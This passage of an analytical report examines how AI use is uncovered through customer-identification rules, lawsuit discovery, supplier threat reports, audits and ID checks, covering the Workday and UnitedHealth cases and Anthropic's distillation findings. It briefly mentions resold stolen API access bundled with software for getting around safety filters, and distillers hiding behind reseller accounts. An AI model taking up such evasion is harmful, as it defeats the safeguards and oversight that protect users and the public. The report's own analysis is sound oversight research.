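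That reply does not apply to people who query finished models. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries is more like surveilling communications than like financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy laws would allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement needs. A rule could require suppliers to identify account holders without recording their queries. The records would then show who the customers were but not why they used the model, which was also the problem with the Clearview logs.

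The objection Egan and Heim concede most openly is that customers will move abroad. If only the United States imposed checks, customers who valued privacy would go to countries with looser rules. American companies would lose their business, and American officials would lose track of them. Egan and Heim proposed persuading allied governments to adopt the same rules and, if necessary, withholding American chips from countries that refused. They cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run, most of them belonging to leading American technology companies. In the November rule, Commerce makes a similar threat, saying it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

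This pressure should work better on training than on ordinary use, because a developer that needs thousands of connected chips has few suppliers to choose from, while a person who only wants answers can use a foreign supplier or download an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier.

### Who would see the file

Know-your-customer (KYC) records inform the supplier, but not necessarily regulators or the public. Microsoft, for example, knew that the Israeli military was buying AI services long before the public did. Whether regulators or the public learn anything from the records depends on the rule's reporting requirements, which have received much less attention than what suppliers should collect.

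Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would receive reports only on customers that matched a high-risk profile. Cloud companies would keep the other files and hand them over if an investigation or inspection required it. Under the 2024 proposal, each company would have sent Commerce a yearly certification that its identification programme was working, plus the reports on foreigners training large models, but would have kept the details of most customers to itself. The November rule requires businesses to investigate their customers, and Commerce would see most of the results only when a business applied for a licence or came under investigation.

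Information that reaches the government may still stay secret. Federal law exempts banks' suspicious activity reports from freedom-of-information requests. Export law keeps information from licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest, although congressional committees can ask for it. The Remote Access Security Act would extend this confidentiality to applications to provide remote access, so a reporter who asked Commerce which foreign companies had applied to rent American chips would probably not be told.

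Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public list of customers would reveal business plans and could endanger people who use AI for sensitive work. But a regulator that receives only reports of high-risk customers can verify little. If no supplier has reported a particular company, that company may have no account anywhere, an account below the threshold, or a large account that did not match the profile. The regulator would need the power to ask every supplier about the company by name and get an answer to tell which is true. Private set intersection could make this less intrusive by letting a supplier compare its customers with the regulator's list without revealing the customers who aren't on it. It would still miss any customer that had signed up under a name the regulator did not know.

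## From 2023: lawsuits force out customer lists and usage records

BuzzFeed News needed a leak to see who had used Clearview, but a court can order a company to hand over its records. In an American civil case, this happens during discovery, when each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. The parties can also subpoena outsiders, such as the defendant's customers. A company that defies a discovery order risks fines or losing the case.

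Litigants can demand only records that are relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025). Privilege mainly protects confidential dealings between lawyers and their clients. A journalist who is just curious about a supplier's customers has no claim, and so no right to discovery.

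Someone who does have a claim usually has to get it past a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if everything in the complaint were true. Bussing calls this a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiff therefore has to describe the wrong in some detail before seeing most of the documents that could prove it.

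Discovery also doesn't put anything on the public record by itself. The parties exchange documents privately, and the judge often signs a protective order that limits who may read them. The public may see a document if one side later files it with the court, unless the judge seals it.

### The employers on Workday's list

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, many of which use it to take job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company for discrimination. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and been rejected at the screening stage every time.

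Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley try again. In July 2024 she allowed part of the second version to proceed, on the theory that the software disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it. Lin pointed to the number of rejections and to their timing, since some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley could find these clues in his own inbox, but an applicant whose automated rejection arrived three weeks later, during business hours, would have had much less evidence that software had made the decision.

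In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to choose to join. To join, applicants over 40 had to show that Workday's AI features had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Few applicants could know this, so the court needed Workday to identify the employers that had the features.

The two sides disagreed about which features counted. Workday's own recruiting product included Candidate Skills Match, which compares a CV with a job posting. Workday had also bought HiredScore in 2024. HiredScore's software includes Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product, acquired after Mobley sued. Lin rejected the argument on 29 July 2025 and ordered the company to list the customers using HiredScore's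 AI features, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025). Workday had until 20 August to propose a timetable for identifying them.

The parties then disputed who would see the names. The plaintiffs wanted applicants to pick their employers from a menu of all Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would be unfair to those customers and could hurt its position in the market, HR Dive reported. Lin accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that publishing even the general customer list could harm Workday.

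Lin settled the procedure two days later in the *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Applicants would type in the names of employers to which they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday had to give an outside administrator a list of every employer that had used Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight or Fetch between that date and 9 September 2025, along with common misspellings of the employers' names. The administrator would compare the applicants' entries with the list and tell each applicant whether they could join.

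This arrangement is a little like the private set intersection that Egan and Heim suggested for cloud companies, but it relies on a trusted person instead of cryptography. It reveals a small amount about the list, because an applicant who entered only one employer would learn from the answer whether that employer was on it.

Lin left Workday's list open to challenge. The court would decide disputes over whether a customer belonged on it, and if discovery showed that the list was incomplete, Workday would pay to screen the rejected applicants again. The tentative version had covered employers that "enabled" the features, while the final one covered those that "used" them. The difference could matter because a company might enable a feature that its recruiters then ignore.

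The August order left open whether the plaintiffs themselves would get the list. They received "a customer list" on 7 October 2025, two years and seven months after Mobley sued, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Lin did not specify in the 2026 order whether this was the list of AI users or a broader one. No version of it appears to be public.

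By mid-January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers had not subpoenaed any customers, and they seemed not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents for months after Workday sent them. Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers disputed this and said they were in talks with possible co-counsel, including the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). Even when a court lets a party request information, someone has to pay lawyers to review it.

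### What Workday could keep back

After the plaintiffs sent subpoenas, some customers told them to get the data from Workday, which said the data belonged to its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler sided with Workday on this point in May 2026. Workday's contracts let it release a customer's data under a court order but gave it no right to obtain the data on demand. Beeler therefore found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the data, though she encouraged everyone to cooperate.

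Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over the results of its tests for bias. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, which were meant to help them give legal advice, so the results were privileged. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm, conclude that other companies should put their lawyers in charge of such testing. That is sensible advice for a defendant, but if many companies follow it, discovery will yield less of the evidence that overseers would most want.

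The plaintiffs did get the reports Workday gave the government on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it said could include millions of applicants. It argued that for most of those who had joined, there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

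One of Workday's arguments includes rare data on how common the features are. The plaintiffs' written statements described applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday argued that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from both groups. Only about 18% of these employers had switched a feature on, even though every applicant in the case had reason to suspect AI, and this is more useful to an overseer than Workday's comparison.

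Workday can also identify employers that had not enabled the features, which few channels can do. Suppose that 18% of its customers use them and that its list misses one in twenty of those users. By the formula from the first section, a customer not on the list has about a 1% chance of being a user. This comes close to verifying that an employer doesn't use Workday's features, as long as Workday reports its records honestly, but the employer might still screen applicants with another company's product.

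### UnitedHealth's predictions

UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, runs Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the public health insurance for older Americans. In 2023, the families of two deceased members sued the company, alleging that a tool called nH Predict had overridden doctors' decisions on care after a hospital stay. The families could name the tool from the start, but they did not know how much it influenced the insurer's decisions.

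In February 2025, a judge threw out several of the plaintiffs' claims but kept those for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so using a machine to make them could breach the contract. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) points out that the surviving claims determined what the plaintiffs could ask UnitedHealth to disclose. An insurer whose documents made no such promise might have had to disclose far less.

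UnitedHealth first tried to limit discovery to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). The insurer still resisted requests about its use of AI, and the plaintiffs went back to the judge. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that in March 2026 the judge granted all or part of six of the seven categories of documents they wanted.

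Discovery has so far established very little in public, though the plaintiffs' lawyers may by now know a good deal about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. UnitedHealth got more time in May to produce the documents, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to September. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the tool replaced doctors' judgment.

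### When the supplier goes to court

Suppliers can use discovery too, including against people whose names they don't know. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten anonymous defendants in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and used them to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. It also alleged that they had sold this access to others, along with software for getting around the safety filters. The alleged scheme was part of a wider trade in resold access.

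Microsoft's logs led to the wrong people, because each key belonged to the customer who had lost it. Even a perfect identity check on that customer would have identified a victim. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, which gave the company more evidence and upset the group. Members began guessing in their chat channels who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

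Two months is very quick compared with Mobley's case. Microsoft already had logs, investigators and a strong commercial reason to pursue the group, and it did not have to persuade a reluctant supplier to cooperate. But the people named were those Microsoft accused of running or supplying the scheme. Most of their customers, who were also undisclosed users, remained anonymous.

In April 2026, during its litigation with the Pentagon, Anthropic told the court that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models. No judge had to compel this disclosure, and it served Anthropic's own case. But a false statement to a court would carry a heavy penalty, so Anthropic's statement is better evidence than the anonymous remarks about the Maduro raid. It covers what the supplier can see and does not include which units use Claude or what they use it for.

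Further lawsuits may not reveal much more. When a company challenges a government decision, the court normally relies on the file the agency compiled, and discovery is rare. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. Discovery is least likely to expose the same users that records requests fail to reach.

### Lawyers who gave themselves away

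Some AI users are discovered in court without any demand for documents. In 2023 two New York lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions nobody else could find. One of them, Steven Schwartz, admitted that the decisions came from ChatGPT. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or strongly implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 cases worldwide by the end of 2025 and has grown since. Many of the people it lists were representing themselves.

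The database counts careless users. To appear in it, someone has to use a chatbot that makes an error, fail to check the answer, face an opponent or judge who does check, and have the court mention the error in a decision. Suppose 1,000 lawyers use chatbots for research, 20 of them file an invented citation, and courts catch half. The database would then include 1% of the users, and it would miss everyone who looked up their cases before filing. The count could fall while use rises if models invent fewer citations or lawyers buy software that checks them.

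In a criminal case, the police may know that face recognition produced the suspect's name, while the defence sees only what came afterwards, such as a witness choosing the suspect's picture from a set of photographs. The witness's choice can then look like independent evidence.

*State v. Arteaga* (2023) arose after New Jersey police sent an image from a robbery investigation to the New York police, whose face recognition system returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. His lawyers knew this and asked for details of the system. The trial judge refused, but an appeals court ordered the prosecution to provide them, including the software's error rates and any changes made to the photograph. Defendants can request such details only if they know that the police used face recognition, and they may never find out unless the prosecution has a duty to tell them.

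### How far compulsion reaches

Evidence from discovery is usually more accurate than an answer to a reporter, because a company's officers may have to swear to it and the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and some means of finding them. Discovery should therefore reduce false denials like those BuzzFeed News got from 69 public bodies, but it cannot eliminate them. If an employer never knew about a recruiter's private chatbot account, even an honest search will turn up nothing to hand over.

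The delay is harder to fix. The plaintiffs against UnitedHealth waited more than two years for their main discovery order, and a supplier that deletes prompts after 30 days would normally have deleted the relevant ones by then. American law partly deals with this by requiring parties to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI went further and ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. But the duty to preserve evidence doesn't protect records deleted in the months or years before anyone suspects there are grounds to sue.

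Which users lawsuits expose depends on who has been hurt and whether they have noticed. Workday's customers came under scrutiny because rejected applicants blamed its software. A bank that uses a frontier model to write internal reports may never injure anyone who could sue, and an army's victims will rarely get into court. Even a successful suit forces disclosure from only one supplier or user, and its competitors don't have to disclose anything unless someone subpoenas them.

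Discovery does not need a defendant's consent, but a defendant can often end it by paying to settle the case, and most civil cases settle. The plaintiffs may be satisfied with the money, and the protective order will generally still bind their lawyers. A newspaper can ask the judge to unseal court filings, but it has no general right to the much larger set of documents that the parties exchanged but never filed.

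## From 2024: AI companies report what they find in their own logs

AI companies can search their own records without a court order, and since early 2024 some have published part of what they find. These reports are mostly about users who had hidden from the company as well as from the public. For example, OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so people who use ChatGPT there have to disguise their location.

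### From odd traffic to a name

Besides the account, payment details and prompts, a supplier usually has records of when its customers connect and from which network addresses, and outsiders have none of this information. Any one of these clues can mislead. The name may be false, a middleman may have paid, and a VPN hides the user's real address by relaying traffic through another computer. Investigators therefore look for several clues that agree.

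Repetition often prompts AI companies to investigate. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary unless tens of thousands of variations on it come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An investigation can also start with a tip, as when OpenAI looked into a pro-Russian campaign in Africa after a lead from Meta, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

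The investigators then work out which accounts belong together and where their users are. Anthropic linked one group of accounts by their shared payment methods and coordinated request timing. OpenAI found ChatGPT users writing emails for a consulting firm that was supposedly in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They also kept mainland office hours, but this proves little about their location because Hong Kong is in the same time zone.

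Users often supply the best evidence themselves. A member of a Cambodian fraud ring who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Investigators can also search the internet for text that the model wrote. An account linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, but could not confirm how they got there.

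A user's country is easier to identify than their employer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of users who wrote like people who work with China's police, asking for risk assessments of protests and petitions. OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

### The reports since 2024

The first report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), came out on 14 February. It covered five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. They had used OpenAI's models to translate documents, find coding errors and draft text for phishing emails. OpenAI thought its models gave them little they could not get elsewhere.

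SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) reports that Microsoft, which had shared information with OpenAI, published its own findings the same day, along with principles for dealing with such users. OpenAI closed the accounts and promised to keep telling the public about state-linked misuse "when warranted".

That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) extended this reporting to propaganda. By June 2025, a single OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), had ten case studies, including ones on job scams and comment spam.

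Some users came back or used several suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people, apparently in China, who used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American company, partly for what looked like a surveillance project. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the people behind a Russian campaign it had exposed in October 2024 were trying to use its models again a year later, and were also trying other companies' video tools. Closing an account stops the use on one service, but the supplier can then no longer see what the user does.

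In one case from the February 2026 report, a single account revealed a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI then found one of the campaign's hashtags online, attached to memes that its own models did not seem to have made.

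The user's reports described an organisation with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. OpenAI banned one account. It learned about the rest of the organisation only because the user wanted help with their writing, and it could not check everything they claimed.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russians ran a supposed research body called the Social Research Center and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russians used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and to update their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for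 influence campaigns*. The Iranians pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists.

OpenAI saw signs that the Russians were connected to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but it did not formally attribute their campaign to anyone. It did not name any person or organisation behind the Iranian campaign.

### What the reports leave out

The reports are collections of cases, so they cannot show how common such users are. OpenAI usually says it banned "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts. To judge the method, an overseer would need to know how many accounts the investigators examined, how many they cleared and how many bans they later reversed. Without those figures, an overseer could not tell whether a rise in the number of cases came from more misuse or more investigators.

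Nobody can count the users whom a supplier missed, and OpenAI conceded in its first report that it would not stop every instance. The delay before disclosure gives some indication of the problem. OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles to the Iranian campaign's invented journalists, and the earliest dated from July 2025, 15 months before its report on the campaign. OpenAI may have found the accounts long before it reported them, or the operators may have started using ChatGPT late, but the public had no warning in the meantime.

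False accusations are also hard to rule out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

Fortune (2026) did its own checks and found that one person on the institute's list of authors had not known she was on it, and that others had died before the institute existed. This supports OpenAI's doubts about the institute, but it does not show who was using the ChatGPT accounts, because only OpenAI has that evidence.

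### Anthropic names three laboratories

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude for distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access to it in China.

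Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. These counts do not measure how much using Claude improved each company's own models, since a small set of well-chosen answers can improve a model more than a large set of ordinary ones.

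The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. A programmer who uses Claude all day could send that many within weeks, so a typical account would not have stood out by volume alone. But volume varied widely between accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of them, which works out to more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence", on grounds that varied from one company to the next:

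- **DeepSeek:** details attached to the requests led to specific researchers at the company. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful training material.
- **Moonshot:** details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** Anthropic relied on request details and technical infrastructure, and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. It caught this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

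In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. This is a reasonable basis for attribution, but other explanations are possible. A researcher might use Claude through a reseller without the employer's knowledge, though that is easier to believe for the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek than for the 13 million attributed to MiniMax. Any heavy customer might also switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic said it was publishing to make the evidence available, but its post describes the kinds of evidence without including the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them.

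The companies gained access through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. It mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say whether these accounts are among the 24,000, or how it separated one customer's requests from another's. If it separated some of them incorrectly, its totals for the three companies include other customers' prompts.

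### What three government agencies added

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. They said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and had taken in billions of tokens.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic in February | When it distilled American models, according to the agencies | Models it targeted, according to the agencies |
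|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| Alibaba | Not named | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| StepFun | Not named | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | Not named | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The clearest benefit of combining evidence is that it covers more of a company's AI use. Anthropic could see from its logs that DeepSeek used Claude, but not that it also used three other companies' models. The agencies say the Chinese companies spread their requests over several suppliers so that no single supplier would see them all. Besides the distillation, the agencies also describe ordinary use, saying that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

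The advisory names three companies that Anthropic's post did not, but only StepFun and Z.AI seem to have been new to the public in September. Anthropic had publicly accused the third, Alibaba, around April of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI had made accusations on 12 February, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had between them identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by the time of a White House memo on 23 April. A State Department cable then named the same three, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

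The StepFun case is the more informative of the two. If the agencies are right, StepFun was distilling several Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026, shortly before Anthropic published a post that did not mention it. Anthropic may have missed the traffic, seen it without identifying its source, or known it was StepFun's and decided not to publish that. Outsiders cannot tell which, and how far they can rely on a supplier's reports depends on the answer.

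It is also unclear how much of the advisory came from pooling suppliers' logs, since the agencies had seven more months than Anthropic and the NSA has its own intelligence. In April the White House had said it planned to share intelligence with AI companies. The advisory still urges suppliers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, so they cannot have been doing this as fully as the agencies wanted.

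Official evidence can contain mistakes too. The advisory says DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list of models must be wrong. For Moonshot, the agencies list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an account. These problems do not undermine the main accusation, which several companies' evidence supports, but they are a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as established.

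### How China and others replied

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the September accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is often legitimate. They complain that the companies used false accounts to get access they could not buy. Liu's reported reply does not address the accounts.

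An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the dispute has let the United States carry its domestic policy agenda into its diplomacy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that the American companies are in an awkward position to complain, because authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work. The companies also don't all agree about distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

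In the advisory, the agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

### The customer behind the reseller

The resellers that Anthropic described belong to the same kind of trade that Zhang and colleagues studied from the buyers' side. The advisory calls them "transfer stations". It also describes aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and automatically obscure information about the user before passing a request on. Some of the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

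Anthropic could identify the distillers because they sent huge numbers of similar prompts. A foreign ministry whose staff sent fifty varied questions a day through the same reseller would produce no such pattern. Suppliers therefore probably detect a much larger share of industrial-scale users than of light users with good reason to hide their use.

Suspicion can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong. The agencies recommend that suppliers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A customer whose account is closed can at least appeal. If suppliers followed the agencies' advice, they would hear fewer complaints from innocent customers and so have less evidence of how often their suspicions are wrong.

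### What a supplier has reason to publish

Monitoring by suppliers is the only channel that covers users all the time. A records request or a lawsuit covers particular bodies over a particular period, whereas a supplier can notice a campaign while it is happening, as Anthropic did with MiniMax. The supplier does not need the user's consent, but disclosure depends on the supplier's own decisions about what to search for, which cases to pursue and which to publish.

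Those decisions affect its business. In its post, Anthropic named three competitors and argued that their apparent progress depended on American models. It concluded that export controls, which it supports, were working better than they seemed. Anthropic could be right on both points, but it chose the evidence and benefits from the conclusion. The government's motives are partly commercial too. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, urged AI companies to act against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", MeriTalk reported.

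OpenAI's report of June 2026 raises a similar problem. One group of apparently Chinese accounts had posed as Americans who blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Another group criticised American tariffs and seemed to belong to a network that spread false stories about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI depends on data centres, and the second group's network had attacked the company by name. OpenAI said that neither campaign attracted much of an audience. The public has an interest in knowing about both, but a supplier might be less eager to report an equally small campaign that praised its products.

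The reports also concentrate on users who break the rules. All five groups in the first report came from countries hostile to the United States, and OpenAI does not serve at least two of those countries. A government agency that pays under its own name and follows its contract gives the supplier no reason to write about it, and the contract may require confidentiality. Reporters revealed the Israeli military's purchases of GPT-4 and the Pentagon's reported use of Claude in Venezuela. Anyone who relied only on threat reports would get a very distorted picture of which states use frontier models.

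### The case for discretion, and for an auditor

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some details. Explaining exactly how they caught someone would help others avoid detection. Publishing a wrong name could ruin an innocent company, and publishing prompts could expose the people mentioned in them, such as the dissidents in the Chinese police case. Early publication can also spoil an investigation. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, who can act on them without the public seeing them.

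An independent auditor could check much of this without publishing it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use non-public information to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security, including claims about deliberate misuse. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

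An audit of threat reports could start with the bans. The auditor would draw a random sample of closed accounts, review the evidence for each and estimate how often the supplier was wrong. The auditor would then compare the supplier's internal list of identified users with its published reports to see whether it tended to leave out certain countries or customers. An auditor could find out, for instance, whether Anthropic knew about StepFun in February.

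Undetected users are a much harder problem. Suppose a supplier has 10 million accounts and has missed 24,000 fraudulent ones, the same number Anthropic reported finding. A random sample of 3,000 accounts would include about seven of them, enough for a rough estimate if the auditor could recognise them. But if a foreign intelligence service had only ten accounts, the sample would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

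The auditor would also depend on the same records as the supplier, so a reseller's account would still hide the people behind it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems and users change, and they recommend automated monitoring between full reviews.

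## 2025 and 2026: AI companies begin to check who their users are

An AI company that cannot tell who is behind an account can ask for identity documents before granting access. OpenAI began doing this for some customers in April 2025, and Anthropic followed a year later. No American rule required this, because the customer checks now in force cover people who use advanced chips, not people who query a finished model.

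### OpenAI begins with developers

OpenAI's first check applied to organisations that use its models through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. To use some of the most advanced models, an organisation had to become a "Verified Organization", which required someone to submit a government ID from a country that OpenAI serves (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use (Singh, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, 2025).

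Checking a person's passport reveals little about the organisation they claim to represent. OpenAI's current help page, *API Organization Verification*, describes a separate business check for some products. The applicant gives the organisation's legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the organisation for risk. The page does not mention beneficial owners, whom a bank would have to identify, though the risk screening may cover them.

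The identity check requires a physical, unexpired photo ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run thousands of accounts, as the resellers serving Chinese AI companies did. An applicant who fails keeps the access they already had, so an organisation that is content with OpenAI's other models may never have to identify itself.

OpenAI's models refuse many requests for help with hacking techniques, because a criminal and a security tester may ask the same question. In February 2026 the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some refusals for people who verify their identity, and it later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak.

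Individual applicants go through Persona Identities, an identity-verification company. They face a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and a review of signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October 2026 individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device used to log in. The ID check connects a real person to the account, and the key keeps out a thief who has only the password. A member can still lend the key to a colleague.

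OpenAI may vet an enterprise customer as a whole instead of checking each user, according to its troubleshooting guide. An organisation can also attest that its own login system resists phishing, whereas an individual would have to meet OpenAI's security rules. OpenAI then knows which company has access, and the company decides which employees use the model. OpenAI's terms for the programme forbid passing the access on to customers or other outsiders.

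OpenAI's verification process has malfunctioned at least once. The company says it corrected a technical issue, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their holders to apply again. It does not say what went wrong or how many accounts were involved. Some people had probably gained access without a proper check, because a fault that only rejected applicants would have left no access to remove.

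### Anthropic begins with consumers

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, also through Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users need an original, physical passport, driving licence, national identity card or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges.

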